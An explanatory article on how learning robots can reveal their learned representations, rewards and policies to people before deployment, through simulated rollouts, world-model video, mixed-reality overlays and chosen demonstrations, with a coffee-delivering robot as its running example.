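# How a robot can show people what it intends to do before it is deployed

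## What a robot has learned, and what it could show before deployment

Robots have long replayed motions that a person recorded or programmed. Many newer robots learn from people who demonstrate a task, or correct and rate the robot's attempts, and then extrapolate to situations that nobody demonstrated. A robot can extrapolate wrongly, and the person responsible for it may find out only when it acts. Researchers in human-robot interaction have therefore looked for ways to let that person inspect what the robot has learned before it starts work. The robot's software can show its behaviour in simulation, display which factors its learned model uses and how it scores outcomes, or produce a description in ordinary language.

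An owner might teach a home robot to carry coffee down a long kitchen table by guiding its arm through the delivery a dozen times. Each time, a laptop sits in the middle of the table, and the owner steers the mug around it along the right-hand edge. The robot then delivers coffee without spilling any. It may have learned to keep the mug away from the laptop, or it may have learned to follow the right-hand edge, which would have produced the same motion in every lesson. The difference shows only when somebody moves the laptop to the right-hand edge, and a robot that learned to follow the edge carries hot coffee over the keyboard.

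### Policy, reward function and representation

A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that a robot uses to pick an action in each situation. For the coffee robot, an action is a small movement of the arm, and the robot picks one after another until the mug arrives. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a starting situation, in simulation or in the world. A *simulated demonstration* is a simulated rollout that a person watches to judge the policy before the robot acts in the world.

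A *reward function*, also called the robot's objective, assigns a numerical score to states and actions, and the robot should act to maximise that score. Suppose the score for a delivery is minus the length of the route in metres, minus a penalty *w* if the mug passes over the laptop. The direct route is 2 metres long and crosses the laptop, so it scores −2 − *w*. The detour is 3 metres long and scores −3. A robot that maximises this score takes the detour only if *w* is greater than 1.

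Length of route and closeness to the laptop are *features*, aspects of a situation that the robot can express as numbers. The features that a learned model uses make up its *representation*. A designer may list them explicitly, or they may be implicit in a neural network that turns camera images into movements.

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 100 papers on robot learning, uses one notation for a robot's representation, policy and reward function. The robot receives observations $o_R$ from its sensors and turns them into a representation $\phi_R(o_R)$. Its policy $\pi_R(a_R \mid \phi_R(o_R))$ gives the probability of each action $a_R$, and its reward function $r_\theta(\phi_R(o_R))$ gives a score. Both take only the representation as input. If $\phi_R$ leaves out the position of the laptop, no policy or reward function built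 on it can respond to where the laptop is, however many lessons the owner gives.

The review distinguishes two ways of learning from people. In *imitation learning*, the robot learns a policy directly by copying the person's actions in each situation. It needs no theory of why the person acted that way, but it also copies their mistakes and does badly in situations unlike the lessons. In *reward learning*, the robot treats the person's demonstrations, corrections, or choices between two attempts as evidence about a reward function in the person's head. It estimates that function and then looks for a policy that maximises it. A robot that has learned *why* the mug went round the laptop is more likely to succeed when the table is rearranged, but reward learning needs a large amount of data and an assumption about how people behave.

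Unlike a robot trained by imitation, a reward learner has a learned reward function to display, although it may be a neural network that no owner could read.

### Misaligned representations

Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, call a robot's representation misaligned when the robot has learned to track different aspects of the task from those the person cares about. They do not expect careful specification to prevent this, because designers train the robot in one place and other people use it elsewhere. For example, breaking a few mugs is acceptable in a laboratory that is testing new grips but not in a kitchen, and some owners want their coffee fast while others want no spills.

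The later review turns the idea into a formula. Write $\phi_H(o_H)$ for the person's own representation, computed from what the person observes. Alignment between robot and person is then

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^T \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \rVert^2 - \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R).$$

The sum measures how closely a linear transformation *F* can reconstruct the person's features from the robot's, across all sequences of situations *s*. Requiring *F* to be linear is a proxy for requiring the reconstruction to be easy. The last term adds a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for each extra dimension of the robot's representation, because superfluous features make spurious correlations more likely.

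Suppose the coffee robot's owner cares about the length of the route, the tilt of the mug and the distance to the laptop. A robot that tracks only length and tilt scores poorly, because no weighting of those two can recover the distance to the laptop. A robot that tracks all three, plus the distance to the right-hand edge of the table, can recover everything the owner cares about and receives a small penalty for the extra feature. That penalty is important despite its size, because the robot could wrongly attribute the owner's detours to the distance from the table's edge.

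Nobody can compute this number for a real owner, because $\phi_H$ is in the owner's head. Bobu and colleagues say that they offer no practical solution to the optimisation, and they use it to compare approaches. They also want a representation that people can interpret. The formula has no separate term for this, but they argue that once the robot has a good translation from its features to the person's, it can show the person examples labelled with that translation.

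Some evidence suggests that teaching a robot features directly helps. Bobu and Peng describe a lesson called a *feature trace*, in which a person moves the robot from a state where a feature is strongly present to one where it is absent. The coffee robot's owner, for example, would hold the mug above the keyboard and then move it away. In an earlier experiment that Bobu and colleagues reproduce, a robot that learned its features one at a time from people had about a third of the alignment error of a robot that worked from raw observations. The advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy, so an owner who has taught the robot a laptop feature still has reason to check what it learned.

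### The proposal to show the task first

Most of Bobu and Peng's 2022 paper is about how information flows from person to robot. In a passage on interfaces, they turn to the reverse direction, where they write that "less work has been done", and propose that a robot show the person "what it *thinks* is the correct desired task" before deployment. They suggest doing this through simulated demonstrations of the robot's proposed policy or a natural-language description of the intended behaviour. The idea takes up two sentences, and they neither build nor test such an interface. Later, they list the question of how a robot would best demonstrate its learned features to a person as needing more work.

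Bobu and colleagues returned to this point two years later with an argument for it. A robot that gets puzzling input from its teacher has to decide whether its representation is missing something or the teacher was just clumsy. They argue that giving the person tools to inspect the representation removes this difficulty, because people know what they want the robot to do. That is mostly true of the coffee robot's owner, who surely knows that coffee should be kept away from laptops. But the owner also has to notice, from whatever is on the screen, that the robot learned something else. Whether owners can detect such errors is an empirical question that the argument does not address.

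In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) found many methods relevant to showing people what a robot has learned, but in two separate literatures. Researchers who explain robot learning mostly make opaque models interpretable and give little thought to the physical device that conveys the explanation. Researchers who build visual, haptic and auditory interfaces seldom design them to communicate what a robot has learned. Habibian and colleagues try to connect the two literatures, and their review covers how a robot communicates back to its teacher during teaching.

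That scope only partly overlaps with inspection before deployment. Habibian and colleagues distinguish implicit from explicit communication. Communication is implicit when the person picks up what the robot has learned as a by-product of teaching it. In some methods, for example, the robot shows two candidate motions and asks which the person prefers. If the coffee robot offers one route over the laptop and one around it, the owner can infer that it has not yet learned which to take. Communication is explicit when the system turns its learned model into a signal meant for the person, such as a screen display highlighting the regions the robot has learned to reach. In their own case study, people taught a robot arm by hand while interfaces conveyed what it was learning, and the results supported the claim that such feedback improves the interaction for both sides. Improving teaching is different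 from catching a fault in a finished policy, so the study bears only indirectly on Bobu and Peng's proposal.

### What each display would reveal about the laptop

A display of the **representation** would show the owner whether the robot's learned model includes the laptop. If the only features displayed are route length, tilt and distance to the table edge, the robot cannot be avoiding the laptop, whatever it did in the lessons. Seeing the laptop on the list is much weaker evidence, because the robot may have learned the feature badly. For example, a number labelled "distance to laptop" may actually track distance to the middle of the table. Labelled examples of the kind that Bobu and colleagues suggest could expose this error if some of them show the laptop away from the middle of the table. The robot may also have learned the feature correctly but give it almost no weight.

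The weight *w* is part of the **reward function**. Suppose the robot has learned a penalty *w* of 0.5. On the owner's table, the direct route now scores −2.5 and the detour −3, so the robot goes straight over the keyboard. A display of the reward function could show that it favours passing over the laptop whenever this saves more than half a metre of travel. Most owners would object to that, but if they saw only "0.5", they would have little idea whether to worry. A learned reward function with thousands of parameters doesn't even have a single number to show them. Knowing the reward function also isn't enough to predict what the robot will do, because its policy may fail to maximise the score. For example, a neural network that trained mostly with the laptop in the middle of the table may steer badly when the laptop is at the edge, even with a penalty of 3.

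Showing people the **policy** through rollouts lets them see the robot's route, including whether a mug passes over a keyboard, without having to understand a score. The situations chosen for the rollouts heavily affect what people can learn from them. The robot that avoids laptops and the robot that follows the edge behave the same way on the table from the lessons, but a rollout with the laptop at the edge shows the difference. The robot with the penalty of 0.5 is harder to catch. If the laptop sits where a detour is only 2.2 metres long, the detour scores −2.2, compared with −2.5 for passing over the laptop, so the robot goes around. Someone who watched only that rollout would approve the robot, even though it fails on the owner's table.

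Watching a rollout fail rarely tells the observer why, a weakness that Bobu and colleagues point out for robot behaviour in general. An owner who sees simulated coffee above a simulated keyboard cannot tell whether the laptop is missing from the representation, whether the reward gives it too little weight or whether the policy is maximising the reward poorly. The cause hardly matters for deciding whether to switch the robot on, but the owner needs to know it to decide what to teach the robot next, and displays of features and rewards are better for that. Natural language can describe the representation ("I track the laptop"), the reward ("I would rather go a metre further than pass over it") or the policy ("I will go round it on the left"), but its particular risk is that a fluent sentence may misdescribe what the policy does.

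### Signals, explanations and automatic checks

Some related techniques serve other purposes. A robot can signal its intent while it moves, with a light or an early turn of the arm, so that a person nearby can get out of the way or press a stop button. The coffee robot's owner would then have a second or two to save the laptop. Explanations after a failure help people diagnose what went wrong. Bobu and colleagues note that much of the work on explainable robots has gone into these explanations, and object that where safety is at stake, as with self-driving cars, people may not be able to wait until something fails.

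Automatic verification, in which a program checks a policy against a formal condition, happens before deployment and needs no human judge during the check. It could cover far more situations than any owner would watch. But somebody has to write the condition first, for example that the mug must never come within 30 centimetres of a laptop, and a person who thought of that condition would have told the robot about laptops anyway. Showing a person what the robot intends to do is meant to catch violations of requirements that nobody has written down.

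A robot can also look for its own misalignment. In one method that Bobu and Peng describe, the robot models its teacher as noisily rational, choosing each option with a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, $e^{\beta r}$. The number $\beta$ can serve as the robot's confidence that its reward explains the teacher's choices. Suppose the coffee robot knows only about route length, and its teacher chooses a 3-metre detour over the 2-metre direct route five times in a row. With $\beta = 1$, each detour has a probability of about 27%, and all five have a probability of about 0.14%. With $\beta = 0$, the teacher's choices are random, and five detours have a probability of about 3%. Because the lower value fits better, the robot's confidence falls, and it can discard the lesson, learn less from it, or stop and ask for help.

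This works up to a point. A careless teacher who wanders about the table also produces low confidence, and Bobu and Peng say it is difficult to tell that case from a missing feature. They consider another failure more fundamental, and the coffee robot is an example. If the representation lacks the laptop but includes the right-hand edge of the table, then "stay near the edge" fits every lesson perfectly, so confidence stays high and the owner gets no warning. More varied lessons would eventually reveal the mistake, but one simulated demonstration with the laptop at the edge would also reveal it if the owner watched.

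### A legal duty to communicate planned actions

A broadly similar requirement will apply in the European Union from 20 January 2027 under its machinery safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Point 1.1.6(g) of Annex III, which lists essential health and safety requirements, covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, for example "what it is going to do and why".

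The duty is weaker than Bobu and Peng's proposal. It appears in a list of ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, and it does not specify when the communication must happen. A message just before the arm moves would seem to satisfy the wording, and the point does not require anyone to show a person the learned policy before deployment. The duty also may not apply to the coffee robot, because the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that are already covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. The preamble gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example.

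A July 2026 amendment did not change this. Under the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date for the machinery rules.

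## Turning a policy into simulated demonstrations

The coffee robot's owner can watch a delivery before the robot makes one only if some software stands in for the kitchen. That software produces a simulated demonstration in five steps:

1. A person or a random generator chooses a starting situation, such as the positions of the arm, the mug and the laptop.
2. The policy receives an observation of that situation, usually one or more camera images, and picks an action.
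3. A predictor estimates what the robot's cameras would show after that action.
4. The policy receives the estimate as its next observation and picks another action, and so on until the delivery ends or time runs out.
5. A renderer draws the run for the owner, on a screen or in a headset.

The policy picks an action $a_t \sim \pi_R(\cdot \mid \phi_R(o_t))$, and a predictor $M$ supplies the next observation, $o_{t+1} = M(o_t, a_t)$. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on testing robot policies inside learned video models, describes nearly the same loop, but its policy also takes the instruction and the robot's state as inputs.

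Because each prediction becomes the input to the next step, mistakes accumulate. Suppose a predictor has a 98% chance of getting each second of a run right, independently of the other seconds. It would get an entire 8-second clip right about 85% of the time, but an entire one-minute coffee delivery only about 30% of the time.

### Previewing a plan and sampling a policy

Some robots don't need the loop. A conventional motion planner computes the whole path before the arm moves, as a list of joint angles and times, so software can draw that path without predicting anything except the arm's motion. If the motors follow the list, the preview accurately shows where the arm will go. It doesn't show what happens to the mug if the gripper drops it, and the arm would still complete the planned path.

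A learned policy usually picks each action after observing the result of the last one. If the mug slips, the policy may pick it up again, or move an empty gripper over the keyboard. The owner who watches one run sees one sample of the policy's behaviour, and a different slip would have led to a different run. Many policies also pick actions partly at random, so runs can differ even when they start from the same situation.

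Researchers call a simulation *closed-loop* if the policy chooses each action from the predicted observations, and *open-loop* if the software plays back actions fixed in advance. The choice of predictor has more influence in a closed loop. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) points out that the same policy can take different actions in different world models because it responds to the frames they generate. If the simulated mug tilts when a real one would not, the coffee robot starts correcting the tilt, and the owner then sees a delivery that the real robot would not make.

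### Physics simulators and digital twins

A physics simulator calculates what happens next from equations of motion and a hand-built model of the scene, which gives the shape, mass and friction of every object. A *digital twin* is a simulated replica of one particular machine or site. Physics simulators make it easy to repeat a run exactly, or to move the laptop 20 centimetres and run the simulation again.

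They also take a lot of work to build. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives three reasons. Realistic digital versions of the objects have to be collected or created, soft objects and people are hard to simulate accurately, and making the simulated camera images look real can take experts months. The last problem is serious for a policy that picks its actions from images. The coffee robot might fail to avoid a simulated laptop only because the laptop doesn't look real, and the owner would then reject a policy that works with real laptops.

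NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) uses a digital twin to check drives for its Mars rovers, which are too far away to steer live. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data to set the waypoints, a job that human planners normally do. Before sending the drive commands to Mars, engineers ran them through the digital twin and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which JPL says was to ensure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the simulation also projected the rover's positions and checked for hazards along the route.

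The engineers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that Claude had not received showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers split the route into shorter segments there. Anthropic, which has an interest in a good result, says the route otherwise held up well. Neither organisation reports that the simulation caught any faults.

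This case is closer to previewing a plan than to sampling a policy, because Claude's output was a fixed list of waypoints. But the list did not determine the rover's exact path, because Perseverance's navigation system steers around obstacles between waypoints.

### Overlays on the real workspace

An augmented-reality or mixed-reality overlay, seen through a headset or tablet, draws the robot's planned motion over the person's view of the real workspace. Nobody has to model the table, because the person can see it. The coffee robot's owner would see a virtual mug pass over the real laptop even if the robot's software had no record of the laptop.

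Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, tested whether such an overlay helps people foresee collisions. They asked 32 people to judge whether the arm of a Baxter robot would hit blocks on a table, and arranged the blocks so that some hid others. Each person judged the same 14 motions in three ways:

- **Headset:** A HoloLens showed the planned motion as a series of blue virtual arms over the real scene, and participants could walk around it.
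- **Monitor:** A desktop screen showed the same virtual arms in a depth-camera scan of the table, and participants changed the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard.
- **No preview:** The real arm moved, and participants pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

| | Headset | Monitor | No preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
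| Mean time per motion | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | not comparable |

Sensitivity measures how well a person can tell collisions from safe motions, separately from any tendency to answer "collision". The formula is $d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$, where the hit rate is the share of collisions the person catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of safe motions they wrongly flag, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For someone who favours neither answer, a $d'$ of 1.79 means catching about 81% of collisions and wrongly flagging about 19% of safe motions, while a $d'$ of 0.94 means catching about 68% and wrongly flagging about 32%.

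The headset did significantly better than both alternatives. It also took 38% less time than the monitor. The paper reports this as a 62% decrease, but 62% is how much longer the monitor took than the headset. The monitor was not significantly more accurate than no preview, even though every participant did the no-preview condition first, so practice should, if anything, have favoured the monitor. A simulated demonstration on an ordinary screen may therefore add little when the fault involves depth.

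Even with the headset, people misjudged about a quarter of the motions, though the question was simple. Some reported that the virtual arm did not always line up with the real robot. The headset also had a small field of view, and it drew the virtual arm in front of real blocks that should have hidden it. The motions were fixed plans between two fixed points, so the experiment did not test whether people can judge what a robot has learned.

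*Augmented Reality interface to verify Robot Learning* (Diehl, Plopski and colleagues, 2020) describes an interface that lets a person check a taught behaviour before the robot carries it out. A virtual robot performs the task in the real environment while a description of the current action appears alongside. Diehl and colleagues built three designs with different displays and tested how well each one helped 18 people detect errors. According to a review by Habibian and colleagues, participants made errors at the same rate with augmented reality as with a screen, but preferred augmented reality, which seemed more natural to them.

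This result is hard to reconcile with the large advantage that Rosen and colleagues found. A study with 18 participants could easily miss a moderate difference. The difference in tasks may also explain the discrepancy. Spotting a collision with a half-hidden block depends on depth, which Habibian and colleagues say a flat screen can hide, whereas people can see from any angle that a robot has picked up the wrong object.

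A small follow-up from the same university suggests that errors are hard to see when a run looks successful. In *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2*, a master's thesis that Diehl supervised, Gad (2024) showed four participants a virtual robot that was meant to stack a red cube on a blue one. Gad had put a fault in seven of the ten runs, such as a gripper that opened too early. Participants identified 97% of the failures, missing about one in 28. The difficult run looked successful but ended with the blue cube on top of the red one, and people could tell only by replaying it and comparing the robot's movements with the displayed plan. The sample was tiny, and all the participants had seen a correct run beforehand. A home robot's owner would have an idea of a good delivery but no correct run to compare it with.

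Gad's virtual robot could not move the real cubes, so coloured slabs showed where each cube would have landed. Any overlay of a policy that reacts to events has the same problem. After the virtual arm "moves" a cube, the real camera still shows it in its old place, so the policy needs a prediction of what the camera would have shown. A learned policy therefore needs a simulator or a world model to supply that prediction, which makes it harder to overlay than a fixed plan. Newer software such as *ROS2MR* (2026), which connects a widely used set of robot planning tools to mixed-reality displays, also concentrates on planned trajectories.

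### Video from learned world models

A *world model* is a model that predicts what will follow from an action, often as video. It learns from recordings how scenes change, so nobody has to specify physical properties such as a mug's friction. The Gemini Robotics Team built one by further training Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. Given the current camera image and a sequence of future arm positions, it generates the frames that should follow. It generates views from four cameras together because the robot policies take all four as input.

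The team used the simulator to run eight policies, all versions of a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. The robot was ALOHA 2, which has two arms and works at a table. Each simulated run started from a real photograph and lasted 8 seconds, with the policy choosing about a second of movement at a time. People scored the resulting video as a success or a failure. The team tested the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction, spread over five tasks, in the simulator and on real robots. Including later experiments, it ran more than 1,600 real trials. The simulated success rates gave an accurate ranking of the eight policies and rose and fell with the real rates, but were lower.

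The team then tested scenes unlike the training data. An image-editing model changed the starting photograph by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and the team rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce the success rate least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The Pearson correlation *r* between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), where 0 is perfect, was 0.06. For each condition, this measure finds the largest real difference in success rate between it and any condition that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences. If the real success rates in two conditions are 70% and 60% and the simulator reverses their order, the MMRV is 0.10.

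Both measures suit a developer choosing between policies. A simulator that halved every policy's success rate would still get perfect scores on both (*r* = 1, MMRV = 0), even though its clips would show many failures that would not happen on the real robot.

Some of the clips revealed faults that a success rate would hide. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy often went for a familiar banana instead. When told to quickly grab a red block, it touched a person's hand in the simulated scene, and when told to close a laptop, it closed it while a pair of scissors was still lying on it. The team staged the last two scenes with props and saw the same behaviour on the real robot. These examples don't show how many simulated accidents would not have happened on the real robot, or how many real accidents the simulator would have missed.

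Several papers report similar comparisons. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a world model on a robot's unsupervised play with objects, and found that the types of failure the model predicted also broadly matched the real ones. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a model that predicts touch as well as vision. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), GPT-5 rather than a person judged whether the generated videos showed success. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports a weaker match, and *DreamTrue* (2026) compared its videos with a physics simulator rather than with real robots.

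| Work | Source of the actions | Size of the comparison | Agreement on success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team, changed scenes | Policy reacts to generated video | One policy, four kinds of change | *r* = 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | Policy reacts to generated video | 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy | *r* = 0.88 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Policy reacts to generated video | Three policies, four tasks | mean *r* = 0.89 |
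| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Given action sequence | Six policies, 540 runs | *r* = 0.98 |
| *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model* | Recorded action sequence | Seven policies, 105 runs | *r* = 0.61 |
| *DreamTrue* | Given action sequence | Four policies, 240 runs | average error of 7 percentage points |

For the highest correlation in the table, the model received the first image of each session and the full sequence of actions recorded from the real robot. Those actions include the policy's reactions to real events. For example, an arm going back for a second attempt shows that the first one failed. No such recording exists before deployment, so the closed-loop results are better evidence about previews.

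The real success rates are also uncertain. If a policy succeeds half the time, its success rate measured over 20 real runs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would not match the measured rates exactly.

### Where simulated and real runs differ

**Contact** is difficult for every kind of renderer. In one version of his preview, Gad could not get the virtual gripper to hold a cube by friction, so he switched off the cube's gravity and attached it to the gripper's finger. The cube then followed the hand, with the finger partly inside it. A cube attached this way can never slip, so the preview cannot reveal a weak grip. Gad's user study used another robot model, which did grip by friction. The Gemini Robotics Team reports that learned video still has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects, and that liquids are hard for physics simulators.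 The coffee robot's owner could reasonably trust a preview to show the mug's route but doubt that it would show a spill.

**Missing objects** cause a different kind of error. A simulator contains only what a person or sensor put into it, so if the scan of the kitchen left out a charging cable, the simulated arm will never catch on it. The sand ripples on Mars were a mild case, since the orbital images showed them, but not clearly. In *Happily Error After* (2023), a robot arm failed to detect a hammer, a screwdriver or a banana, one of three objects on a table, and participants corrected the mistake through virtual reality or a screen. A preview showing only the detected objects would look complete to anyone who didn't compare it with the table. An overlay makes that comparison easy, which is its main advantage over a fully simulated scene.

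**Invented events and hidden failures** are the particular weakness of learned video. The Gemini Robotics Team shows a clip in which a new object appears while the gripper handles something else. Most viewers would notice that and discard the clip. A failed grasp that turns into a successful one is more dangerous because the video looks fine. *DreamTrue* found this pattern in its baseline world models. A line fitted to their results gives a predicted success rate of $0.919x + 0.087$ for a true rate of $x$, so a policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed about 18% of the time. Training against such false completions cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also compared two world models with a real robot and found that both made the tasks look easier than they were.

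The Veo-based simulator erred in the other direction, so viewers cannot apply one correction to all simulators. People miss faults when a simulator is too optimistic and reject good policies when it is too pessimistic.

A simulator can also get the overall success rate right while most of its successful clips are wrong. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* reports that its videos reproduced 33% of real successes, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on real successes and real failures) of 63%. For 105 runs, these percentages work out to 9 real successes, of which the model reproduced 3, and 96 real failures, of which it showed 7 as successes. The model therefore showed 10 successes, close to the real total of 9, but in 7 of those clips the real robot had failed. A person who watches clips to decide whether to trust a robot needs the individual clips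 to be right, and few of the 2026 comparisons report how often they are.

### What random rollouts reveal

Even if the simulator is perfect and the owner never overlooks a fault, the owner sees only a sample of situations. If a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of situations and the starting situations are independent random draws, $n$ rollouts will all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$.

| Rollouts watched | Fault in 10% of situations | Fault in 1% | Fault in 0.1% |
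|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | practically 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 5% |

Ten clean rollouts are therefore weak evidence. A policy that fails in a quarter of all situations would still complete ten rollouts without failing about 6% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing a 1% fault to 5% takes about 300 rollouts, or five hours of viewing for one-minute mug deliveries. Achieving the same 5% chance for a fault that occurs in one situation out of a thousand would take 50 hours. If the robot makes ten deliveries a day, that fault would still occur about once every hundred days.

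Faults are easier to miss with real simulators and real viewers. Suppose the simulator reproduces half of the faulty runs as faulty, and the owner notices three quarters of the faults shown. For a fault that occurs in 1% of runs, each rollout then gives the owner a 0.375% chance of noticing it, and 300 rollouts miss it about 32% of the time. Bringing the chance of a miss back down to 5% would take about 800 rollouts. If 5% of the good runs also look faulty, 300 rollouts produce about 15 false alarms and, on average, about one genuine catch, and the owner has to tell them apart.

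The formula also assumes that the random draws cover the situations the robot will meet. If 300 rollouts all place the laptop within a few centimetres of the middle of the table, they show little more than one rollout would. They would never expose the robot that follows the right-hand edge, although a single well-chosen rollout would.

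## Choosing demonstrations that teach the robot's objective

Moving the laptop to the edge of the table exposes the robot that follows the edge, but somebody has to think of moving it. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for software to choose which runs to show. The method assumes that people infer a robot's objective from its behaviour. Given a model of how viewers make that inference, software can search for situations in which the robot's behaviour would lead a viewer to infer its actual reward function. A viewer who has understood the reward function should then be able to predict what the robot will do in new situations. This is a form of *machine teaching*, in which a computer that is given the answer picks examples from which a learner can work it out.

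### The limits of watching more runs

A simpler approach is to show people many runs and let them get used to the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tested this with HERB, a real two-armed robot, reaching for a bottle on a table. In the first experiment, 25 people watched recordings of 13 reaches, each with the bottle in a different place. Before and after this training, they chose which of three motions they expected in a given situation. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, where guessing would give about 33%. It didn't improve for two bottle positions at the limits of the task, neither of which was in the training. Participants still rated their confidence in predicting the robot at 5.8 out of 7 on average.

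A second group watched HERB move less naturally, using its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Their accuracy rose only from 34% to 48%. Even after training, when the more natural motion was among the options, they chose it slightly more often than the robot's real motion. Dragan and Srinivasa then tried 21 and 29 examples with new participants. Accuracy was no better than with 13 examples, and with 29 it was lower. The researchers could not explain the drop, but the result suggests that the choice of runs deserves more attention than the number of runs.

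### What a detour reveals

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) explains the idea with a robot that delivers packages across a grid. The robot loses 1 point for each step and another 3 for each muddy square. The viewer knows that mud and steps matter but doesn't know how many points the robot loses for mud.

Suppose the direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one muddy square, while going around takes 6 steps. The direct route scores −4 − 3 = −7 and the detour scores −6, so the robot goes around. A viewer who sees it take 2 extra steps to avoid the mud can conclude that the penalty for a muddy square is at least 2. On another map, the mud forms a longer barrier, so going around takes 8 steps. The direct route still scores −7, but the detour now scores −8, so the robot walks through the mud. Because it crosses the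 mud to save 4 steps, the viewer can conclude that the penalty is at most 4.

| Extra steps needed to avoid the mud | What the robot does | What the viewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Goes around | Mud costs at least 2 |
| 4 | Crosses | Mud costs at most 4 |
| 6 | Crosses | Mud costs at most 6 |

The last map adds no information once the viewer has seen the robot cross to save 4 steps. The first two maps together show that the penalty for crossing is between 2 and 4, and more runs on them would not narrow this range.

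This reasoning works for any reward that is a weighted sum of features. Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the feature totals for a run $\xi$, here the number of muddy squares and the number of steps, and let $\theta$ list their weights. The run's reward is

$$R_\theta(\xi) = \theta^\top \phi(\xi).$$

If the robot chooses run $\xi$ over an alternative $\xi'$, and always picks the run with the highest reward, then its weights must satisfy

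$$\theta^\top\big(\phi(\xi) - \phi(\xi')\big) \geq 0.$$

For the detour, the totals are (0, 6) compared with (1, 4), so the inequality becomes $-\theta_{\text{mud}} + 2\theta_{\text{step}} \geq 0$. With $\theta_{\text{step}} = -1$, this means $\theta_{\text{mud}} \leq -2$. For the crossing, the totals are (1, 4) compared with (0, 8), which gives $\theta_{\text{mud}} \geq -4$.

Each inequality divides the plane of possible weight pairs along a straight line and rules out the pairs on one side. With more than two features, the line becomes a flat surface, and the remaining side is called a *half-space*. Weights that lie in all the half-spaces are consistent with everything the viewer has seen.

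A robot's behaviour reveals only the ratio between its weights. A robot with costs of 6 for mud and 2 for a step would take the same routes as one with costs of 3 and 1. Lee and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector at 1, so the possible weights form a circle for two features and a sphere for three. The smaller the part of the circle or sphere that is still consistent with the runs a viewer has seen, the more informative those runs were. In the mud example, the viewer starts with the full 360 degrees. The detour leaves an arc of about 27 degrees, assuming the viewer also concludes that steps have a cost because the robot doesn't wander pointlessly. The crossing then cuts the arc to about 13 degrees.

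### From exact to approximate learners

Working backwards from behaviour to a reward function is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Robots use it to learn from people, and Huang and colleagues swap the roles. Their viewer starts with a prior belief $P(\theta)$ over possible weights and updates it after watching runs $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ in different situations:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta).$$

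The learner model specifies $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$, how plausible a viewer would find a run if the robot had weights $\theta$. An *exact* learner gives a run a plausibility of 1 if no other run would score higher under those weights, and 0 otherwise. A single run that is even slightly worse than the best one under $\theta$ therefore rules out those weights permanently.

Suppose the viewer considers mud costs of 1, 3 and 5 equally likely. If the robot takes 2 extra steps to avoid mud, the exact learner rules out a cost of 1. If the robot also crosses mud to save 4 steps, the learner rules out 5 and is certain that the cost is 3.

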